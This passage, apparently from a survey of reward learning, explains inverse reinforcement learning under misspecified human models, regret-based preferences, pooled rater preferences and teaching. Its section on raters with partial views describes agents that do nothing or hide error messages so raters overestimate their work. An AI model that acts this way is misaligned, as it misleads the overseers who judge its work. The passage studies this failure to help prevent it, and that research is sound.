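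They illustrate a possible alternative with a game of poker. Alice holds a full house, which beats almost anything Bob could have, but Bob is betting with great confidence. Instead of folding, she calls his bet, which means they compare hands. Perhaps she wants his money and judged from her cards that she would probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by losing, and judged from his confidence that she would. Her action is the same in both cases, though the two rewards are exact opposites. An observer who could see the procedure in her head would know whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and so which reward she had.

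An observer who looks inside the procedure must still assume that they have correctly identified which part represents the chance of winning. Variable names suggest which part it is in a computer program, but the parts of a brain have no such labels.

The choice of planner also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose an advertising system shows someone a misleading advert and she buys the product. If the learner assumes that she is always rational, it infers that she wanted the product, which implies that the system should show more such adverts. If the planner allows for people being misled, the same purchase can count as a mistake.

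### Learning people's biases from data

Engineers could also try to learn the planner instead of assuming one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The usual explanation is that people underestimate how long tasks take. A learner that instead attributes the missed deadline to a preference for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so he can do it again.

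Shah and colleagues used a neural network to represent the planner and trained it on simulated demonstrators in randomly generated mazes. Some demonstrators were optimal. Others discounted future rewards hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged how likely they were to slip. Each type also had a version with Boltzmann noise.

The researchers needed assumptions about the demonstrator. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar mazes, but this alone cannot distinguish a person who pursues a reward from one who consistently does the worst thing for the opposite reward. So they added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the learner the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations, which it used to learn the planner. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. They built in that assumption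 by first training the network to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusting the planner and reward together to fit the demonstrations.

They scored each inferred reward by how much true reward an optimal planner would collect by pursuing it, as a share of the maximum. The averages over all twelve demonstrators were:

| How the learner obtained its planner | Share of the maximum true reward |
|---|---|
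| Learned from mazes with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
| Learned, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The version with no starting point was nearly useless at finding the reward, but it predicted behaviour well. In new mazes, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, against 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner, so an engineer who checked only the predictions would have chosen the worst reward. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, occurring in a working system. A planner and a reward can together predict a person well even if the reward is wrong.

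Learning the planner also introduced error, because the network only approximated good planning. With an optimal demonstrator, the learned versions reached about 87–89% of the maximum, while an exact planning algorithm that assumed near-optimal behaviour reached 98%. The exact algorithm even beat the learned planners on every biased demonstrator without noise, scoring from 87.5% to 98.9%, although its assumption about them was false. But it scored only 9% on the demonstrator whose only flaw was Boltzmann noise. In these mazes, random errors that the model did not allow for did far more damage than most systematic biases. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because a biased demonstrator who still ends up on the best square shows the learner where it is. The demonstrators were all simulated, so the study can't establish which kind of error matters more with people.

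A bias can even help the learner infer the reward, if the learner knows about it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give an example with two rewards beyond a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her choice reveals nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that the same researchers also found that a wrong human model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves.

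### A definition of robustness

No model of how people choose will be exactly right, so it matters how much error a slightly wrong one causes in the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treated two rewards as either equivalent or not, so its analysis did not distinguish small errors from large ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) added a measure of the distance between rewards.

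Let f be the human model that the learner assumes, and g the way the person really turns a reward into a policy. If her true reward is R*, the learner observes g(R*) and settles on some reward R for which f(R) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
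3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.
4. For some R₁ and R₂, f(R₁) and g(R₂) differ.

Condition 1, the main one, requires the inferred reward to always be within ε of the true one. Condition 2 requires the same accuracy when the model is correct. Condition 3 ensures that the learner is never given behaviour its model rules out, and condition 4 excludes the trivial case where the model is correct.

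Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions after removing the differences that never affect how policies are ranked. Among all versions of a reward that differ only by potential shaping and redistribution, they take the smallest and rescale it to length 1. They then take half the distance between the two resulting rewards, which lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the original rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if one is the negative of the other. Simply adding up the squared differences between the original rewards would be misleading. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes no decision but would produce a very large distance, and a reward function with tiny values would be very close to its own negative, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

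### Errors in the noise level, the discount and the odds

A wrong noise level is harmless by this standard because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward. A learner that assumes β = 1 for a person with β = 2 will infer rewards twice as large as the true ones, but the distance between the two is still 0.

In the room with the rug, the assumed β strongly affected the learner's conclusion because the learner had only two candidate rewards, both of a fixed size, and could not make up for a wrong β by rescaling them. For a wrong β to be harmless, the person must also be equally reliable everywhere. If she chooses carefully at some squares and carelessly at others, rescaling the whole reward does not account for the difference.

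Other errors are more serious. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward, and a slightly wrong discount can have this effect. In the earlier example, squares A, B and a goal lie in a line, and a side door at A gives a reward of 6. The person discounts at 0.9, and her choices show that walking on is worth 3 more to her than the door. The learner assumes a discount of 0.91. If x is the reward for reaching B, y the reward for reaching the goal and d the reward for the door, the learner accepts any values where x + 0.91y = d + 3. One solution is x = −901, y = 1,000 and d = 6. At her real discount, these rewards make walking on worth −901 + 900 = −1, so the door is worth far more than the route she prefers.

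The same thing can happen in almost any environment where actions affect which states a person reaches. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.91 cannot detect potential shaping with that discount. At a discount of 0.9, the shaping no longer cancels out, and each arrival in a state s′ adds a remainder of 0.01Φ(s′). The potential Φ can be arbitrarily large, so this remainder can outweigh the original reward. Replacing Φ with −Φ gives a remainder that outweighs it in the opposite direction. The learner then has two rewards that fit equally well but rank policies in nearly opposite orders. The distance between them is close to 1, so the true reward must be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them. Assuming a more accurate discount does not improve this worst case unless the discount is exactly right.

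An error about the environment has the same effect through redistribution. This is the transfer problem, but without the environment having to change. A learner that mistakes 50:50 odds for 51:49 can accept rewards of +4,900 and −5,100 as averaging zero, when they average −100. The same happens if the person is wrong about the odds and the learner assumes she is right.

These errors affect the reward more than they affect imitation. A machine that plans for the same line of squares with the same wrong discount of 0.91 will still walk past the door, because every reward it accepted makes walking on worth 3 more at that discount. The damage appears when someone corrects the discount or uses the reward elsewhere. Skalse and Abate mainly aim to find out what people want, which requires the reward itself to be right.

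### When a nearly correct model is good enough

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also began with a bad worst case but reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the error in the human model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real policy, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the real probability of an action and the probability the model gives it. They measured the error in the reward by the squared distance between its true and inferred parameters.

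The worst-case proof covers actions that vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any human model, any set of demonstrations and any tolerance, however small, the proof constructs a hypothetical person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation. Every demonstrated action is the one this person was most likely to take, yet the squared error of the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

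In a simple case, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner tries to infer a parameter θ, also between 0 and 1. Low numbers give her the most reward when θ is near 0, and high numbers do when it is near 1. She is Boltzmann-rational unless θ is almost exactly 0, in which case she is a billion times more likely than a Boltzmann-rational person to pick each number in a tiny interval around 1. The interval can be so narrow that she still hardly ever picks from it, so her behaviour as a whole is almost Boltzmann-rational. But if the learner's only observation is that she picked 1, it infers that θ is near 1 when it is actually near 0.

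The example needs a bias at exactly the point that the learner happens to observe. It also relies on an oddity of continuous actions, since the single most likely number lies in an interval that she almost never chooses from. Hong and colleagues therefore asked what happens on average over data that the person really generates. Under two assumptions, they proved that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence of the human model

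so the limit on the error shrinks in proportion as the human model improves. The first assumption is that only one reward fits the data best. The second is strong log-concavity, which both the person's real policy and the model must satisfy. It means that if θ varies, the logarithm of the probability of each action traces a curve with a single peak that bends downwards at least as sharply as the constant c requires. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone switch from vanilla to chocolate, raising it further must not make her switch back.

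Sensible people can violate log-concavity. For example, Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Skalse and Abate object that log-concavity is opaque and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it usually holds. They also point out that in most real problems more than one reward ties for the best fit.

The limit can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues derive a separate bound on how much a wrong discount can change the policy. With the settings of their grid experiments (five actions, a highest reward of 3 and a discount of 0.98), this bound allows a divergence of up to 500 if the model assumes a discount of 0.97 instead. A divergence of 1 already means that, on a typical step, the model underestimates the probability of the person's actions by a factor of almost three. The experiments are therefore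 better evidence than the bound that small errors have small effects.

In those grids, simulated people could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or take a longer and more dangerous route to a goal worth 3. Some underestimated the risk of slipping, and others were too impatient. As the learner's model of a person diverged further from how that person actually chose, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew without sudden jumps. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. There, the learner had to infer the pad's location.

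They also recorded ten people playing the game. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them and gave the learner a series of human models that mixed near-optimal play with this imitation. The inferred position became more accurate as the share of imitation increased. This is encouraging, but each model in the series moved directly towards an accurate model of the players. In practice, improving a human model may fix one bias and leave another that the first had been cancelling out.

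The pessimistic and optimistic results are compatible, mostly because they let the learner consider different sets of possible rewards. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the learner knew everything except a single number. Suppose the learner on the line of squares already knows that the door pays 6 and that reaching B pays nothing. With a wrong discount of 0.91, it solves 0.91y = 9 and infers that the goal pays 9.89 instead of 10. The same mistake about the discount that could reverse its ranking now causes an error of about 1%, because knowing the form of the reward rules out the shaped versions that made the reversal possible. If that knowledge is wrong, for instance because she does enjoy reaching B, the learner has one more false assumption.

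The two groups of researchers also disagree about what counts as a large error. A person with β = 1 chooses an option 50.5% of the time if its return is 0.02 higher than the alternative's, and 49.5% of the time if it is 0.02 lower. A model of her choices that is off by one percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. This mistake is negligible by squared distance but as bad as possible by Skalse and Abate's measure, because the ranking is backwards. Squared distance seems right if she chooses almost at random because little is at stake. But if she does so because she is tired or confused, the reversed preference could be about something important to her.

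### People who are still learning what they like

All these models assume that the person knows her own reward. But someone new to a film service may have to watch a few thrillers and comedies to find out which she prefers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses what a system can infer when it sees only her choices, while she also learns how much she enjoys the results.

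They first assume only that the viewer is a no-regret learner, meaning that the average enjoyment she loses by not always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The system can then learn what she likes best but, in general, nothing more. Suppose she likes thrillers and watches them every time. She has no regret whether she hates comedies or likes them just as much. The system has to give the same estimate in both cases, so in at least one of them more observation never shrinks its error.

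Finding the best option is easier. The system can assume that whatever she chose last time is best. If enjoyment runs from 0 to 1 and her total regret after T choices is at most f(T), the total regret of these guesses is at most 1 + f(T). The result also holds for tasks with many states if the system records her last choice in each one. But this method would not help the service decide what to offer once she has seen all the thrillers.

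The system can learn more if the viewer is Boltzmann-rational about her current estimates and those estimates approach the truth quickly enough. It counts how often she has chosen each option and solves the Boltzmann formula for the rewards. Suppose she chooses evenly between thrillers and comedies for her first 100 films, then realises that thrillers are worth 1 more to her, which at β = 1 makes her choose them 73% of the time. The system's estimate of the difference will average about 0.47 after 200 films, 0.89 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 10,000, because her first 100 choices become a smaller share of the total.

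Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version. If the viewer's own total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the system's total error grows only slightly faster than that, so its average error approaches zero. The limit is weaker when she rarely chooses some option, because a few more or fewer choices of it then change the estimate a lot. β must also be known. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that a similar guarantee holds for predicting the viewer's eventual pattern of choices.

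The work is purely theoretical, and its main assumption about people is that their estimates end up correct. If a viewer instead decides after one bad comedy that she dislikes all comedies, and never revises that opinion, the counts will converge on her mistaken estimate. The system cannot detect the error because it has no data on how much she would have enjoyed the films she avoided.

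## What a preference comparison reports

When a rater says that clip A is better than clip B, the Bradley–Terry formula treats her answer as noisy evidence that A has the higher return. But even a careful and honest rater may instead be judging how well someone acted, what the behaviour will lead to, or only the part of it that she could see. The dataset may also combine her answers with those of people who want different things. A learner that treats all these answers as comparisons of return misinterprets the data, and collecting more answers does not correct the error.

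### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Suppose a delivery van gets a reward of −1 for every step it takes until it reaches its destination, four steps away. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in another it drives two steps away. The usual formula compares the total reward in each clip. Both totals are −2, so it predicts that raters will split evenly, but most people would probably choose the first clip.

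Knox and colleagues call the sum of the rewards inside a clip its partial return, and the usual formula the partial-return model. They propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, the return that the decisions in it threw away. If each action has only one possible outcome,

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V(s), the value of state s, is the return of the best policy from there onwards. The van starts at a value of −4. Two steps in the right direction take it to a value of −2, so the regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. Two steps in the wrong direction take it to −6, and the regret is 4, because the van has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. The regret model puts the difference between the two regrets into the same formula as before, and predicts that 98% of raters will choose the first clip.

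When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues remove the effect of luck from the regret. Buying a lottery ticket then counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins, whereas the partial-return model gives the winning clip a higher score. The two models predict the same preferences if both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance.

To find out which model describes people better, the researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and taught them a game in which a van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. The van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. An ordinary square costs $1, a brick square costs $2, a coin adds $1, and a roadblock takes away $1. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers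 excluded people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

Since everyone had learned the same reward, Knox and colleagues could calculate the partial return and the regret of every clip. Among pairs with the same gap in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. The researchers measured each model's fit by cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to people's answers. Guessing scores 0.69, the partial-return model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57%, so the regret model fits best but still predicts any single answer weakly.

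They also fitted a reward to the answers under each model, computed the best policy for that reward, and measured how much true reward the policy earned. With about 180 answers or more, both models led to near-optimal policies, though the regret model's were nearly always slightly better. With between 18 and 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. In this game, using the wrong model of the rater mainly meant that the learner needed more data.

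This comparison makes the partial-return model look better than it otherwise would, because the researchers collected some of the answers purely to help it. Without those answers, its policies did worse than moving at random. The game may also help the regret model, which assumes that people recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues designed the game so that bad behaviour was easy to spot, although the best move was usually hard to find. Raters who lack expertise in a task may not recognise even bad behaviour.

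### The same answers from opposite rewards

The partial-return model would have another weakness even if people followed it exactly. In a simpler version of the game, the van is two steps from its destination and arriving earns nothing extra. A rater compares two clips of two steps each, one on ordinary road and one that includes a brick square. The table shows the effect of adding 2 to the reward for every step.

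| | True reward | True reward plus 2 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return of the clip on ordinary road | −2 | 2 |
| Partial return of the clip with a brick square | −3 | 1 |
| Probability that the rater prefers ordinary road | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Return of driving straight to the destination | −2 | 2 |
| Return of driving in circles for 100 steps first | −102 | 102 |

Adding a positive constant c to the reward at every step raises the total reward of an n-step clip by cn. If two clips have the same length, the difference between their totals stays the same, so no number of such comparisons can reveal c. A complete run of m steps gains cm, so the constant favours longer runs unless all runs have the same length. For example, if a van's run ends when it arrives, a learner that has inferred the reward with a large enough c added will drive the van in circles forever.

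The earlier result by Skalse and colleagues, that noisy comparisons of any two stretches leave the reward undetermined only for impossible steps, depends on comparing stretches of different lengths. A rater who compares one step on ordinary road with two will choose the single step 73% of the time if each step has a reward of −1, and 27% of the time if each has a reward of +1. In practice, people usually compare clips of equal length. Knox and colleagues write that this problem made the partial-return model perform catastrophically in their own experiments on tasks of this kind, until they added a workaround. They suggest that the problem may partly explain why researchers so often make every run the same length.

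For language models, the constant is harmless as long as a whole response counts as one action, because every run then lasts one step. It could matter if a developer used the same reward to train a model over conversations that the model can prolong.

Comparisons based on regret do not have this weakness. A clip has zero regret only if every decision in it was optimal, so raters prefer clips of optimal behaviour to all others, and a learner can infer the best policies from their answers. If steps really earned 1, driving to the destination would be a mistake and raters would judge it worse. Knox and colleagues prove that this works with unlimited data, even if raters never err and the learner doesn't know the discount. The proof assumes that people judge by regret and that the learner knows they do.

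### Value stored as reward

Most learners assume partial return, so they can infer the wrong reward from people who look ahead. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an assistant watches. She would make the same choice whether she likes the taste of vegetables or dislikes it but wants to be healthy. In the first case the assistant should cook more vegetables, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

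In one model, people score a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state it ends in. For two clips with the same starting point and no chance events, this gives the same answers as the regret model. Suppose a rater compares two single steps from the same state, one leading to state x and the other to state y. The reward for the starting state is the same in both, so her answer depends only on the difference in value, V(x) − V(y). A learner that uses the partial-return model treats this difference as a difference in reward between x and y. With unlimited comparisons that link all the states, it infers a reward for each state that equals the state's value, up to a constant.

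Unlike potential shaping, which is harmless, the learned reward doesn't subtract a state's value when the agent leaves, so the agent collects the full value for every step it spends in that state.

Marklund and colleagues show how bad the result can be in an environment with three states. An agent begins in a waiting state, where the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of moving it to a stepping stone, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay put or move on to a goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the waiting state. The calculations here use ε = 0.1 and M = 25.

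Under the best policy, the agent always tries to move on. One round takes 12 steps on average, ten of them spent waiting, and earns 25 − 1 = 24, or 2 per step. Since the task never ends, the value of a state measures how far ahead of this average an agent gets by starting there. An agent at the goal collects 25 where the average is 2, so it is 23 ahead. An agent at the stepping stone first falls 3 behind and then gains 23, so it is 20 ahead.

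| State | True reward | Value, which the learner takes for reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 20 |
| Goal | 25 | 23 |

An agent that optimises the learned reward stays on the stepping stone forever, because that earns 20 per step, while going round by way of the goal earns only (20 + 23)/12, or about 3.6 per step. Its true reward is then −1 per step, which is worse than never leaving the waiting state and is the lowest average that any policy in this environment can produce.

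The agent can stay on the stepping stone even if the learner mistakes only part of the value for reward. With these numbers, a mixture of 84% true reward and 16% value is enough. If the goal gives a reward of 100 but each attempt to leave the waiting state has only a 1% chance of success, 3% value is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, will keep the agent there if the goal is rewarding enough and hard enough to return to. They expect similar problems wherever the best states are rarely available and an agent can linger in a state with high value but little reward.

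The theorem covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues concede that their definition of a mixture is probably too strict for real tasks. Their closest practical case comes from 2018 experiments by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who learn to resist a compulsion for longer and longer periods. Human therapists would rate a first short success highly because it leads to a cure. A system that treated this rating as reward might keep producing short successes, since a cured patient would stop coming.

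A learner whose rewards can differ between actions in the same state may infer a safer reward. If it infers the negative of each action's regret as the reward, the best action in every state gets 0 and all others get less, so the best policies stay the same. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 follow-up by Knox and colleagues, who found that agents nevertheless did poorly in several tasks when the learned reward only approximated negative regret. An approximation could fail in a task with no penalty for delay. Walking back and forth in such a task has no regret, so overestimating the reward for one of those steps by 0.1 makes an endless loop the best plan.

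Another remedy is to change the formula. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), describes a method he and Marklund proposed in 2024, in which the learner fits two functions to the answers, one for reward and one for value. The method needs data that can separate the two. Pairs of single steps from the same state cannot do this, because the reward cancels out and only the value affects the answer. Marklund and colleagues doubt that a learner can separate the two perfectly, and their example shows why an imperfect separation may not be enough.

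### Raters who see only part of what happened

The raters so far have seen the whole clip, but someone rating a chatbot's answer usually does not see the web pages the chatbot read or the commands it ran. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the human model to a rater who sees some of the evidence, forms a belief about what happened and judges the average return under that belief. If the learner assumes she saw everything, it infers how good each course of events looks to her.

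In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent can try to install NumPy, a software library, and the rater sees only a log. The installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 5, failure −1 and not trying 0. The log always shows failures but normally doesn't show successes, so a success looks the same as not trying. The agent can also ask for a detailed log, which proves that the installation worked. The rater dislikes reading it, so success is then worth less, say 4 (the paper doesn't fix the size of this penalty).

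A trusting rater thinks there is a 90% probability that an empty log means success, so she values the log at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A sceptical rater puts the probability at 10% and values the same log at 0.5.

| What the agent does | True average return | Apparent return, trusting rater | Apparent return, sceptical rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs quietly | **2** | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs with a detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | **1.5** |
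| Does not try | 0 | **4.5** | 0.5 |

Installing quietly is best, but neither rater's answers train an agent to do it. An agent trained on the trusting rater's answers does nothing and is credited with an installation. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the agent raises its apparent return by making the rater overestimate its true return more. An agent trained on the sceptical rater's answers produces logs that nobody wants to read. They call this overjustification, where the agent gives up true return to stop the rater from underestimating it. Both definitions concern only returns and the rater's errors, so an agent can meet them without intending anything.

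Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever the optimised policy is worse than the best one and looks better to the rater. The argument starts from the fact that

apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

The optimised policy has a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return, so its overestimation must be larger or its underestimation smaller. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

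The rater in this model does not know how the agent behaves. If she knew its policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, she would realise that an idle agent's empty log means nothing, and her answers would be correct on average. A real rater may learn some of the agent's behaviour over time, but training keeps changing it, so she would have to keep updating what she knows.

A learner could instead allow for the rater's limited view. In the NumPy example, it is enough for the learner to know what she saw and believed in each case. It can infer from other logs how much she values not trying, then combine this with her belief about empty logs to calculate how much she values a quiet success.

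In other cases the answers remain ambiguous. Lang and colleagues also consider an agent that installs CUDA, software for running programs on graphics cards, and can add a command that hides error messages. A successful installation produces the same log with or without this command. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, a learner can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from her answers. Her answers would be the same if both were worth 10, or if success with the command were worth 20 and success without it were worth nothing. A learner that settles on the second possibility will train the agent to hide its errors.

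In general, two return functions produce the same answers if their expected values under the rater's beliefs differ by the same constant, whatever she sees. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best, even with unlimited data and a correct model of the human.

Lang and colleagues tried the correction on simulated raters in four versions of the two examples. The standard method found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected method found it in three. In one of those three, the answers were ambiguous, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

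Lang and colleagues also prove that if no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. It is harder to find out what raters believe, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody has an opinion about the state of every file on a computer. They suggest modelling only people's expectations about the features that matter to them, or letting raters question the agent about what it did, which helps only if the agent answers truthfully.

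### Raters who want different things

Developers usually fit one reward model to the pooled answers of many raters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions she was following.

They prove that a reward model fitted to such data ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average chance of winning a comparison with the others. A voting rule of the same name uses this measure. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts the same number of wins for each option as the data contain. Options that the model scores higher have more predicted wins, so ranking options by score also ranks them by wins. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the options, and a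 reward model flexible enough to give any option any score.

Suppose 100 raters compare three responses, A, B and C, without making mistakes. Sixty rank them A, B, C, and the other forty rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although 60% of the raters prefer A to B. The fitted scores imply the opposite, that B should beat A 58% of the time. B leads only because the data includes C, which every rater ranks below B. If the developer had left C out, A would have had the highest score, so the ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses the raters saw.

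Raters can exploit this. If the sixty who prefer A pretend to like B least, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point to this incentive to misreport, which is well known from elections that use the Borda count.

Whether B is the wrong choice depends on how strongly the raters feel. Suppose the majority value A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, while the minority value B at 10, C at 9 and A at 0. B is then worth 9.4 on average and A only 6. But the majority might instead value B at 1, and the minority might like all three responses almost equally, valuing B at 10, C at 9.5 and A at 9. A is then worth 9.6 on average and B 4.6. The raters give the same answers in both cases, because a comparison does not record the strength of a preference.

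Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method that uses only such comparisons can always rank options by their average worth. They illustrate the harm with a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model therefore gives information about the grant a low score, although a minority of users badly need it. The fitted reward does rank the options correctly if people's tastes vary around the average independently and in the same way for every option.

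Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. One version fits a mean and a variance to each response, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. A wide range is a sign that something missing from the data affects how people judge the response. A developer can then optimise a score near the bottom of the range, which penalises responses that divide raters.

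The researchers tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters judged half of the pairs of responses for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The reward models were trained without labels showing which criterion applied to each pair. The researchers then gave each model pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often it scored the harmful response above the safe one.

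| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, bottom of the range | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, bottom of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method also detected the mixture without any information about it. It estimated that the responses themselves explained a 0.53 share of the variation in scores for the combined data, against 0.89 and 0.77 for the two halves (in the version with a mean and a variance). The improvement on jailbreaks came entirely from using the bottom of the range. When the researchers used the average score instead, the new models scored the harmful response higher in 30.5% and 32.1% of cases, more often than the standard model did. They tested only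 the reward models and did not train a chatbot on them.

The new scores still come from comparisons, so they cannot measure how strongly people feel either. In the example with three responses, both sets of values would produce the same ranges. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open under what conditions the ranges are accurate. Caution can also count against a good response that users disagree about. Information about the Pell Grant divides users just as a harmful answer does, and the version with a mean and a variance penalises a wide range whether the minority loves the response or hates it. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore advise developers to read the responses with wide ranges themselves before releasing a model.

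## Experiments with people who act in order to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. A helpful person would also show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee and what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long, although neither gets her a cup sooner. Researchers call people literal demonstrators if they act to complete the task, and pedagogic demonstrators if they act to show an observer what the task is. Standard IRL assumes a literal demonstrator, so its model of the human is wrong whenever someone teaches. This error may be harmless, because a teacher is trying to make her reward easier to infer.

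### Giving up reward to inform

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe teaching as a game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but only she knows the reward function, so the robot has to infer it by watching her. The robot's later successes add to her total reward, so she has a reason to teach it.

In one example, a woman and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1. She first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. At the start, the robot treats all values of θ as equally likely.

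Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. The table shows what happens if the robot assumes she is a literal demonstrator.

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot infers | The robot makes | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | θ is below 0.5, and 0.25 on average | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | θ is exactly 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 |

By making one of each, she loses 0.02 and gains 4.1. More generally, if she makes staples and the robot copies her, they end up with 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). If she makes one of each, the total is worth 51 whatever θ is. Making one of each is therefore better than making only staples when θ is above 41/92, and by the same argument it is better than making only paperclips when θ is below 51/92. In the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, whereas a literal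 demonstrator would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Her teaching leaves the robot with a slightly wrong estimate of θ. If θ is really 0.46, the robot still infers 0.5, but it does what she wants, since 50 of each are worth 50 to her and 90 staples are worth only 48.6. If all values of θ are equally likely, only about 11% of people in this example have a reason to teach, and teaching raises the average total from 69 to just 69.3.

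Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found larger benefits in a simulation. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each run, and the robot then acted alone from a random square. Rewards depended on the distances to either 3 or 10 fixed points, and the researchers sampled 500 reward functions for each version. An "expert" demonstrator collected as much reward as possible. An "instructive" demonstrator worked out what the learner would expect to see, on average, from someone with her reward, and chose a path that resembled this while still earning reward.

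In one example, the expert walked straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the learner learned little about the rest of the grid. The instructive demonstrator visited both high-reward areas. Across all samples, robots that learned from instructive demonstrations lost less return and inferred more accurate rewards. The loss was smallest when the learner assumed the person was moderately reliable. If it assumed random behaviour, it learned nothing. If it assumed perfect behaviour, many different rewards predicted the same best path, so the demonstrator could not show which one was correct.

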